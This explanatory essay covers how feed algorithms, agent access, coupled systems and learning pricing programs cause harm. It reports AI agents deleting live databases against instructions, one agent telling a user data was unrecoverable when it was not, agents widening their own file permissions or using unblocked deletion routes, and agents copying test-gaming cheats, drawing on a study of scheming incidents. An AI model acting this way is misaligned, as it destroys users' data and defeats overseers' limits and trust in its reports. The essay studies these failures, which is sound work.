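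The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same, at 33% and 32%. Posts from news outlets made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological feed.

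These differences help explain why switching the algorithm off did so little. People who switched it on started following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched it on. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to.

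Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the groups differed from the start. The researchers chose at random who would switch, but people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those on the chronological feed were older and more likely to have been to college, for example. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. The effect of switching to the algorithmic feed was measured in only about 1,200 people, and it seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged.

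It isn't clear why the algorithm favored conservative posts. An expert quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Elon Musk, X's owner, would not have needed to ask for this, because a system that has learned that anger holds attention will promote populist content. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found a similar tilt before Musk bought the company. But they think the effects depend on the owner's preferences, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

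In an earlier and larger study, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform and lasted three months. Without the algorithm, people used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. They tested only switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable political effect on X either, so the study is limited evidence for the conclusion some people drew from it, that feed algorithms have little political influence.

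Leaving a platform seems to affect people more than removing only the algorithm, but it also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized. A similar experiment in 2020 found a reduction in net votes for Trump, but the effect did not reach the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance.

### Changing the order of posts

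A platform's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, so an experiment that switches it on or off can't identify which of them matters. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change, using a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party down the feed for some participants and up for others. People who saw less of this content felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

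The researchers ran the study without needing X's cooperation and showed that the order of posts can affect polarization within days. Because they decided which posts to move, the study doesn't measure how much of the hostility in an ordinary feed comes from engagement ranking.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) examined how one person's reactions affect what others see. Participants used a small news site built for the study, where they chose an article from a ranked list and could then "highlight" it, which was like sharing or liking it. Each click made the article more popular, and popular articles rose in the list for later visitors.

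The researchers compared two versions of the site. In the neutral version, every click added 1 to an article's popularity, and everyone saw the same list. In the other, a click with a highlight added 101, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers saw separate lists. One reader who highlighted an extreme article could therefore outweigh 100 people who only clicked on a moderate one. People with more extreme views highlighted more often, so the articles they preferred rose to the top, where more moderate readers on the same side were more likely to click on them.

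The engagement-driven version led people to read more extreme material and widened the gap between what left-wing and right-wing readers chose. The experiment changed the highlight bonus and the personalization together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although the researchers varied them separately in simulations. It also measured what people clicked on, not whether their opinions changed.

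The site's ranking rule only added numbers and made no predictions about users, yet it produced the kind of result that people often attribute to sophisticated algorithms.

### How much of the harm comes from ranking?

Most of the measured effects are small. A change of two points out of 100, or 0.12 standard deviations, would be hard to notice in any one person, but such effects matter more when a system reaches many people. If the 5.5-point effect on views of the Trump investigations applied to a million people who switched the algorithm on, about 55,000 more of them would consider the investigations unacceptable. The 5.5-point figure shouldn't be applied to everyone on X, because the study covered only active users, and most of them already had the algorithm on.

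A shift in political opinion, whether to the left or right, isn't automatically harmful either, because people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. The stronger complaint is that a ranking rule changed people's views without their knowledge, in a direction that depended on what the company chose to reward.

Users may also be better off with engagement ranking than with no ranking. Hardly anyone would want a feed of posts picked at random from the whole platform. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on increased people's use of the site and had no significant effect on their well-being. But heavier use is weak evidence of benefit when the system selects posts for engagement, just as users' ratings were weak evidence that the flattering version of ChatGPT was good for them.

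A more useful comparison is with other feeds the company could offer, which also have problems. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility but possibly more posts that users already agreed with. Epstein also worries that feeds based on people's values could become echo chambers.

Users can, in principle, correct a feed by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how hard this would be. In the model, people decide deliberately whether to start watching something, but how long they continue depends on impulse. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for 10 minutes on average and useful ones for 4. If she starts only 40% of the tempting videos she is shown, each yields 4 minutes on average, the same as a useful one. She must therefore refuse more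 than 60% of them before the system gets more watch time by showing her useful ones. This effort is worthwhile only if she cares enough about what she will see later.

Shirali found that even a signal that takes slightly more effort, such as an extra click, could make this much easier. X's "not interested" button is such a signal, and it has a large negative weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* praised the platform's earlier formula for giving weight to negative feedback and for apparently not predicting how long a user would pause on a post, since people often stare at things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code does include predicted viewing time, at 0.004 points per second. Taken at face value, this weight would add 0.12 points for a predicted 30 seconds, nearly as much as the holiday photo's entire score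 under the basic weights.

Social networks may also polarize without ranking posts by predicted engagement. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) filled a simulated platform with language-model agents that could post, repost and follow one another, but gave it no algorithm for predicting engagement. The agents still formed partisan clusters, a few accounts got most of the attention, and posts from more extreme agents spread further. If people behave the same way, replacing X's algorithm with a chronological feed would leave much of the problem, because users would still choose whom to follow and what to repost.

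Language-model agents may exaggerate human partisanship, so the simulation is weak evidence about how much real networks would polarize. The simulation also doesn't conflict with the field experiments. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings by reordering posts on a network that was already polarized, and X's algorithm influenced whom people followed, which was one of the choices that drove the simulation.

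## Access: what a system is permitted to do

A system's *access* is what it is able and permitted to do in the world. A social media feed can change what people read, but it has no further effect until somebody reads a post and reacts. Companies give language models far more access when they connect them to command lines, databases and payment accounts, where a model's output can take effect immediately.

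Access is separate from both reach and skill. A million assistants that only suggest commands can't damage a database unless somebody runs a bad suggestion, but one agent with permission to delete the database can destroy it with a single mistake. Similarly, DeepMind's chess network plays like a grandmaster but can only pick a move, while a thermostat with almost no skill can leave a house unheated in winter.

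"Permitted" here means allowed by passwords and other technical controls, regardless of the system's instructions. An agent with a working password has access even if it has been told not to use the password.

### Scope, speed and reversibility

Three things determine how much damage an error can do:

- *Scope* is what the system can touch, such as one test file or every database a company owns.
- *Speed* is how quickly the system can do damage, compared with how quickly somebody can notice and stop it.
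- *Reversibility* is how much people can restore afterwards.

A rough formula combines them:

lasting damage = min(S, r × t) × (1 − u)

Here S is the value of everything the system can touch, r is the damage it does per second, t is the number of seconds before someone stops it, and u is the share of the damage that people can restore. Suppose an agent can touch $100,000 worth of data and destroys $1,000 worth per second. If someone stops it after 20 seconds and a backup restores 90%, the lasting damage is $2,000. If nobody notices for two minutes, the agent destroys everything it can touch, and the lasting damage is $10,000. The formula leaves out the cost of waiting for the repair, which can be high for a business that can't operate without its data.

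People react slowly compared with AI systems. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, someone who took 30 seconds to stop it would lose about 14,000 files.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than 100 hours building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realized. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

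The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which favors the second explanation. The agent also said that it had panicked, but an explanation a language model writes afterwards, at a user's request, is weak evidence of what caused its behavior.

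*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, lost a database through a less direct chain of events. He was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it manages. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the setup that ran his course platform, but he combined them to save $5–10 a month. He had also left Terraform's list on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing platform as missing and began to build duplicates.

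Grigorev stopped this and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old list across, and Claude replaced the new one with it. Claude then said that deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead. But the list now described the real platform, so the command deleted the platform, including two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

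In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so, it looked for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, one command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

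The agent was under instructions not to guess, and not to run destructive commands on the project's code unless the user asked. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

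All three owners got their data back, but Grigorev and Crane needed their cloud providers to find it. In October 2026, Landymore reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. The show couldn't air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

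### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Language-model agents can plan, so these deletions don't show how access lets a system that can't plan cause harm. A better example is the US trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, through software that did not learn or predict anything. In *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

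The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on the old function, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

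That server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost about $2.2 million per customer order. The fault had very little reach, but the server could trade very quickly with the firm's money, and Knight had no backup to restore.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At the average rate of trading, an automatic stop at that limit would have taken effect in under a second. The SEC warned that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

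Knight's loss shows that a system with enough access can do serious harm without learning or having a goal. Learning could still make such faults harder to prevent, because nobody can read a neural network's rule the way an engineer can read ordinary code. An engineer who read Knight's code could have seen that the old function had no working counter.

### 698 incidents on X

A few well-known cases can't show how often agents misbehave or why. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for more cases on X. They were interested in *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and in related behavior such as ignoring an instruction openly. Their method had four steps:

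1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with either scheming or a reaction such as shock. Each post had to include an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read these posts and their screenshots, and scored the evidence for scheming or related behavior from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence and meant that an ordinary mistake was the less plausible explanation.
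4. The researchers merged posts about the same event. The 895 posts that scored 5 or more came down to 698 incidents.

Most of these were borderline, since 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. Two human experts also scored 52 posts, and Claude agreed with their joint verdict slightly better than they agreed with each other (0.77 versus 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the scoring reasonably well, but the scores can't show whether a screenshot is genuine or what the user left out.

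People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, so the sample probably contains too many coding agents and too few systems in hospitals or schools. Many professionals can't post about failures at work, and people don't post about dull ones. The study also lacks a count of the occasions when agents behaved well, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Reported incidents rose from 65 to 319 a month, while the wider pool of posts grew only by a factor of 1.7. Worse behavior could explain this, but so could more people using agents or posting better evidence.

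Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. The severe cases included Grigorev's deletion and one in which a Google coding agent wiped a user's whole drive after he asked it to clear a cache. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that poor understanding may explain such cases better than hidden aims. The agents may have misread instructions, failed to predict consequences or been too easy to manipulate.

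This finding is more persuasive because Claude was told to give lower scores to anything that looked like an ordinary mistake, yet the most damaging incidents that remained still looked like mistakes. In the incident with the strongest evidence of strategy, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used software library. That incident did much less damage.

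### Does the same fault do more harm with more access?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the same tendencies to do much more harm as companies give agents access to infrastructure and finance. Expected harm rises with access even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose an agent makes a destructive error once in 10,000 tasks. The expected loss is one cent per task if the agent can damage only a test copy that costs $100 to rebuild, but $100 per task if it can delete a live database worth $1 million. To bring the expected loss back to one cent, the error rate would have to fall to one in 100 million tasks.

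Railway's software offered two ways to delete a volume, which differed only in whether the customer could undo the deletion. Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion made through its website, so the customer could undo it. A deletion made through the API was immediate, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the PocketOS incident. Earlier that month, another customer had asked for help with a deleted volume, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's forum, that such deletions were permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. The delay gives customers time to undo an agent's mistaken deletion, though it doesn't make the mistake less likely.

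However, the error rate may change. Companies may supervise an agent more closely when it controls something valuable, or wait for a more reliable model before giving it that control. But wider access also brings an agent into situations nobody has tested. The study can't show which effect is stronger because it includes neither error rates nor a measure of what each agent could access.

Low access does not guarantee safety either. The gravest allegation in the data came from a lawsuit linking an OpenAI chatbot to a murder-suicide. The lawsuit alleged that the chatbot encouraged a user's paranoid beliefs, which would have required only conversation.

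### Is the deployer at fault?

One reply is that the blame for these losses belongs with the people who decide what a system may access, not with AI. Amazon made this argument about a December 2025 incident involving Kiro, its coding agent. According to a Financial Times report summarized by The Decoder, Kiro chose to delete and recreate a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the incident affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

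Much of this is true. Grigorev also blamed himself, and ordinary precautions would have prevented all three database deletions. The SEC held Knight responsible for its missing controls, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty. In the SEC's announcement (2013), an official said firms should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. A firm can answer that without knowing why the component might fail, so the advice applies to both old trading code and language models.

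But the reply is about who was to blame, and it doesn't reduce the danger. If any tool with Kiro's permissions could have caused the outage, then access mattered more than anything particular to AI, which is the point of the argument from access. Deployers also can't make a sensible choice about access they don't know they have granted. Lemkin didn't know that his test and live data shared a database, and Crane didn't know what his token could do. Crane complained that Railway had no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that setup didn't make it obvious which one to pick.

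Permissions that suit a person may also be too broad for an agent. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon employees told the Financial Times the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The employees also said the engineers involved hadn't needed a colleague's approval for their changes, which is normally required. A person with Crane's token would probably have used it only for web addresses. Abdelwahab says people who realize they have made a mistake usually stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going.

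Some agents also extend their own access. In incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, one agent changed a settings file so that it could write to files it was only supposed to read. Another, unable to delete files in the usual way, used a method that nobody had blocked. Doing this takes skill, and a program that can't search a disk for passwords has only the access that people give it.

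Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person understands the request. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Before the deletion, Grigorev had read Claude's reason for using Terraform and found it convincing. He now reviews every plan himself and runs the commands by hand, so he loses much of the speed that makes an agent useful.

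## Coupling: simple systems that react to one another

Reading each command before it runs, as Grigorev now does, works when one system's action causes the harm. It can fail when systems are coupled, because each action may look reasonable on its own and may cause harm only when other systems react to it.

Coupled systems can form a *feedback loop*, in which one system's output changes what other systems do, and their reactions become its next input. Suppose two shops sell the same book online for about $20. The first shop's program charges 2% less than the second shop. The second shop has better reviews, so its program charges 10% more than the first. Either rule would be harmless against a competitor with a fixed price. Together they multiply the price by 0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078 in every round of updates, so after 30 rounds the book costs about $190.

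Neither program is designed to produce a high price, and neither shop could have predicted one from its own program alone, because the result depends on both numbers. If the second shop charged only 1% more than the first, the price would fall in every round.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. The SEC investigated together with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Their report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*, describes a chain of reactions that began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index:

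1. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly that made it sell.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which passed the selling on to the stock market.
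3. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts. They then traded some 27,000 contracts within seconds, mostly with one another.
4. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by sending more sell orders, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains.
5. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and soon began to recover.

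The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. The firms that usually act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers in this market together held no more than 6,000 contracts at any time during the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied.

The 9% rule should make the program sell slowly when few people are trading, but trading volume is an unreliable measure of how many buyers are willing, because it also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. In a simplified calculation, suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* trades within a minute, including the sale itself. For each contract sold, the program then sells another 0.09*m* in the next minute. This becomes dangerous when *m* is above about 11, because each round of sales is then larger than the last. If *m* is 5, a sale of 1,000 contracts leads to 450 more, then about 200, and the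 selling dies out. If *m* is 12, the same sale leads to 1,080 more, then 1,166.

The regulators similarly concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large sale, according to the extract in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the fund's program finished its sale in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

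The damage spread beyond the E-mini. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors, some of whom had left standing orders to sell if the price fell. Those orders were simple rules too, and they added to the selling.

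### What caused the crash, and what ended it?

Some market participants reject the regulators' account. Eric Hunsader, who runs the data company Nanex, considers the fund's program a red herring, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. In 2015 the US government blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, alleging that he had placed large sell orders he never intended to carry out.

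In a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined E-mini orders to the millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices, so they think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. The regulators' explanation, a large and badly designed sale in an unsettled market, did fit the data. But nobody can rerun the day without the fund's order, and analysts can't see the code of the other trading programs.

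Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it, so their programs apparently didn't malfunction or switch strategies. Their behavior had been harmless earlier in the week but became part of a crash when it interacted with the fund's order.

Whether the five-second pause caused the recovery is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some share trades were reaching the public price feed later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began labeling these trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary for the recovery.

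If the pause worked, it did so by interrupting the loop, without anyone first having to identify the program at fault. After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges prepared similar pauses for individual stocks whose prices move too far.

People wrote the fund's selling rule, and probably most of the other trading rules at work that day, so the flash crash is evidence about coupling, not about machine learning. Systems that learn could also adapt to one another and settle into behavior that nobody programmed.

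### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

Many companies use software to set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when such programs learn by trial and error in the same simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning.

In the basic version, two firms each choose one of 15 prices in every period, after seeing the two prices from the period before. That makes 225 possible situations. Each firm's program keeps a table with a number Q(*s*, *a*) for every situation *s* and price *a*, which estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the one number it has just tested:

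new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

Here α is the learning rate, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight on future profit, which was 0.95. If the old estimate is 5.00, the profit is 0.30 and the highest estimate for the next situation is 5.20, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random to gather information, but less and less often.

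The program has no model of its rival. It takes the rival's last price as given, and doesn't predict how the rival will respond to a price cut or allow for the fact that the rival is learning too. Later profits feed back into the table, so the program can learn that low prices tend to turn out badly. But its method of setting a price is a shallow heuristic, because it only looks up 15 numbers and picks the highest.

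With production costs of 1, normal competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these two outcomes:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and experimentation tested. In the main experiment, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. The programs never communicated with one another, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

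This result depended on the programs reacting to each other. Programs without access to past prices earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When trained programs faced new partners, the profit gain first fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the programs adapted, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took. The high prices depended mostly on the pairing, so a regulator who tested one program against an unfamiliar opponent could easily miss them.

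### Collusion through biased learning

Economists usually reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that firms defend by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Calvano and colleagues thought their programs had learned to do this. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first made less profit than it would have without the cut.

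Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and saw the same pattern. But when they forced a program to *raise* its price, the rival usually also cut its own, which makes no sense as a punishment for undercutting. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would have returned to high levels after any disturbance.

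They also calculated that the best possible strategy against each trained program would have earned, on average, 17.5% more than the program's partner was earning. Prices therefore stayed high because neither program had learned to profit from undercutting the other, not because of the threat of punishment.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a related effect in simulated financial markets, where trading programs earned collusive profits through biased learning alone. To illustrate the bias with made-up numbers, suppose a bold trade earns 6 or 14 with equal probability, for an average of 10, while a cautious trade always earns 9. If the bold trade earns 14 the first time, the program repeats it and its estimate of the trade's value gradually falls to 10. If the bold trade earns 6, the program switches to the cautious trade and may never correct its low estimate. Underestimates of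 bold trades therefore last longer than overestimates. When every program becomes too cautious in this way, they compete less and all earn more.

Changes to the learning method can remove such effects. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that collusion disappears if the programs update their estimates for all actions at once, including those they didn't take. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. Customers pay the higher price whether the programs maintain it through threats or have stopped looking for a better one, but the difference matters to a regulator because a ban on threats would not address the second case.

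### Is the learning too slow to matter?

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down, and often about a million. With one price change an hour, a million periods would take 114 years. No company would wait that long, and the market would change many times in that time.

Slow learning may not prevent collusion. The simulated programs began to earn more than competitive profits long before they had finished learning. Prices also change much faster in financial markets than in shops, and a million one-second periods would take less than 12 days. Newer methods learn faster too. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used neural networks that apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. They could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly changes. That is still a long time for a petrol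 seller to experiment with prices, and in only 36% of simulations the programs learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2023), whose study Frick summarizes, found that average profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted the software, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. The increase took a couple of years, about as long as people have taken to learn to coordinate prices in a similar market.

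The difference between joint and sole adoption is consistent with coupling, since software that was simply better at setting prices should also have helped a station that used it alone. But we can't tell from the margins what rule the software followed. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Simple pricing rules that don't learn can also raise prices, according to theoretical work cited in *Learning to Charge More* (2025). The petrol station evidence supports the claim that coupled pricing programs can cost customers money, but it doesn't confirm the explanation from the simulations.

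### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Pricing programs exchange only prices, but language-model agents that work in teams read one another's code and messages, so they can pick up one another's methods. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

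Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a set of tests. One test was faulty, and code could pass it only by returning a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to write code that treated the test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents still wrote code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

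Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. This rule is sensible when the tests are right, but these tests were wrong, so the check accepted the code that cheated and rejected the honest work.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would explain both the first cheat and the later ones. But Vaid also ran experiments that deliberately placed cheats in the record, and these also suggest that seeing a cheat makes agents more likely to cheat. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

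| OpenAI model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting figure for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they had an empty team record and didn't see the sentence.

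Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

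Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test and no one cheat. The habit also didn't last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. The spread depended on the model too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

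These agents can plan, but the cheating could spread without any of them planning it, because each agent only had to respond to what it saw. An accepted cheat may have suggested that cheating was allowed, or it may just have shown the agent how to pass. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The second explanation would account for this result.

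The same connections can carry corrections. When honest agents in the networks warned their neighbors about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. In teams, the effect of a warning depended on its timing. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted.

### When the market pushes back

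In the flash crash, selling led to more selling, and in Vaid's networks cheating led to more cheating. Other loops dampen errors because each reaction counteracts the one before it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market with this kind of loop. Every day for 30 days, 50 language-model agents each had to send a load with one of 20 trucking companies. Each agent ranked three companies, and its load went to the highest-ranked one that still had room.

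On the first day, the agents made similar choices. In the standard set-up, which used an OpenAI model, the three most popular companies received 79% of first choices on average. The agents hadn't influenced one another yet, so the similarity came from a shared preference rather than coupling.

The market then reacted in two ways. Popular companies filled up and turned loads away, which gave work to less popular ones. They also raised their prices according to a fixed rule:

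tomorrow's price = today's price × [1 + 0.1 × (demand / capacity − 1)]

A company with three times as much demand as it could handle would therefore charge 20% more the next day, within set limits. By the end of the month, the top three companies' share had fallen to 42%, still above the 18% that random choice would have given them. In one run, the first day's favorite fell from 74% of first choices to about 12%.

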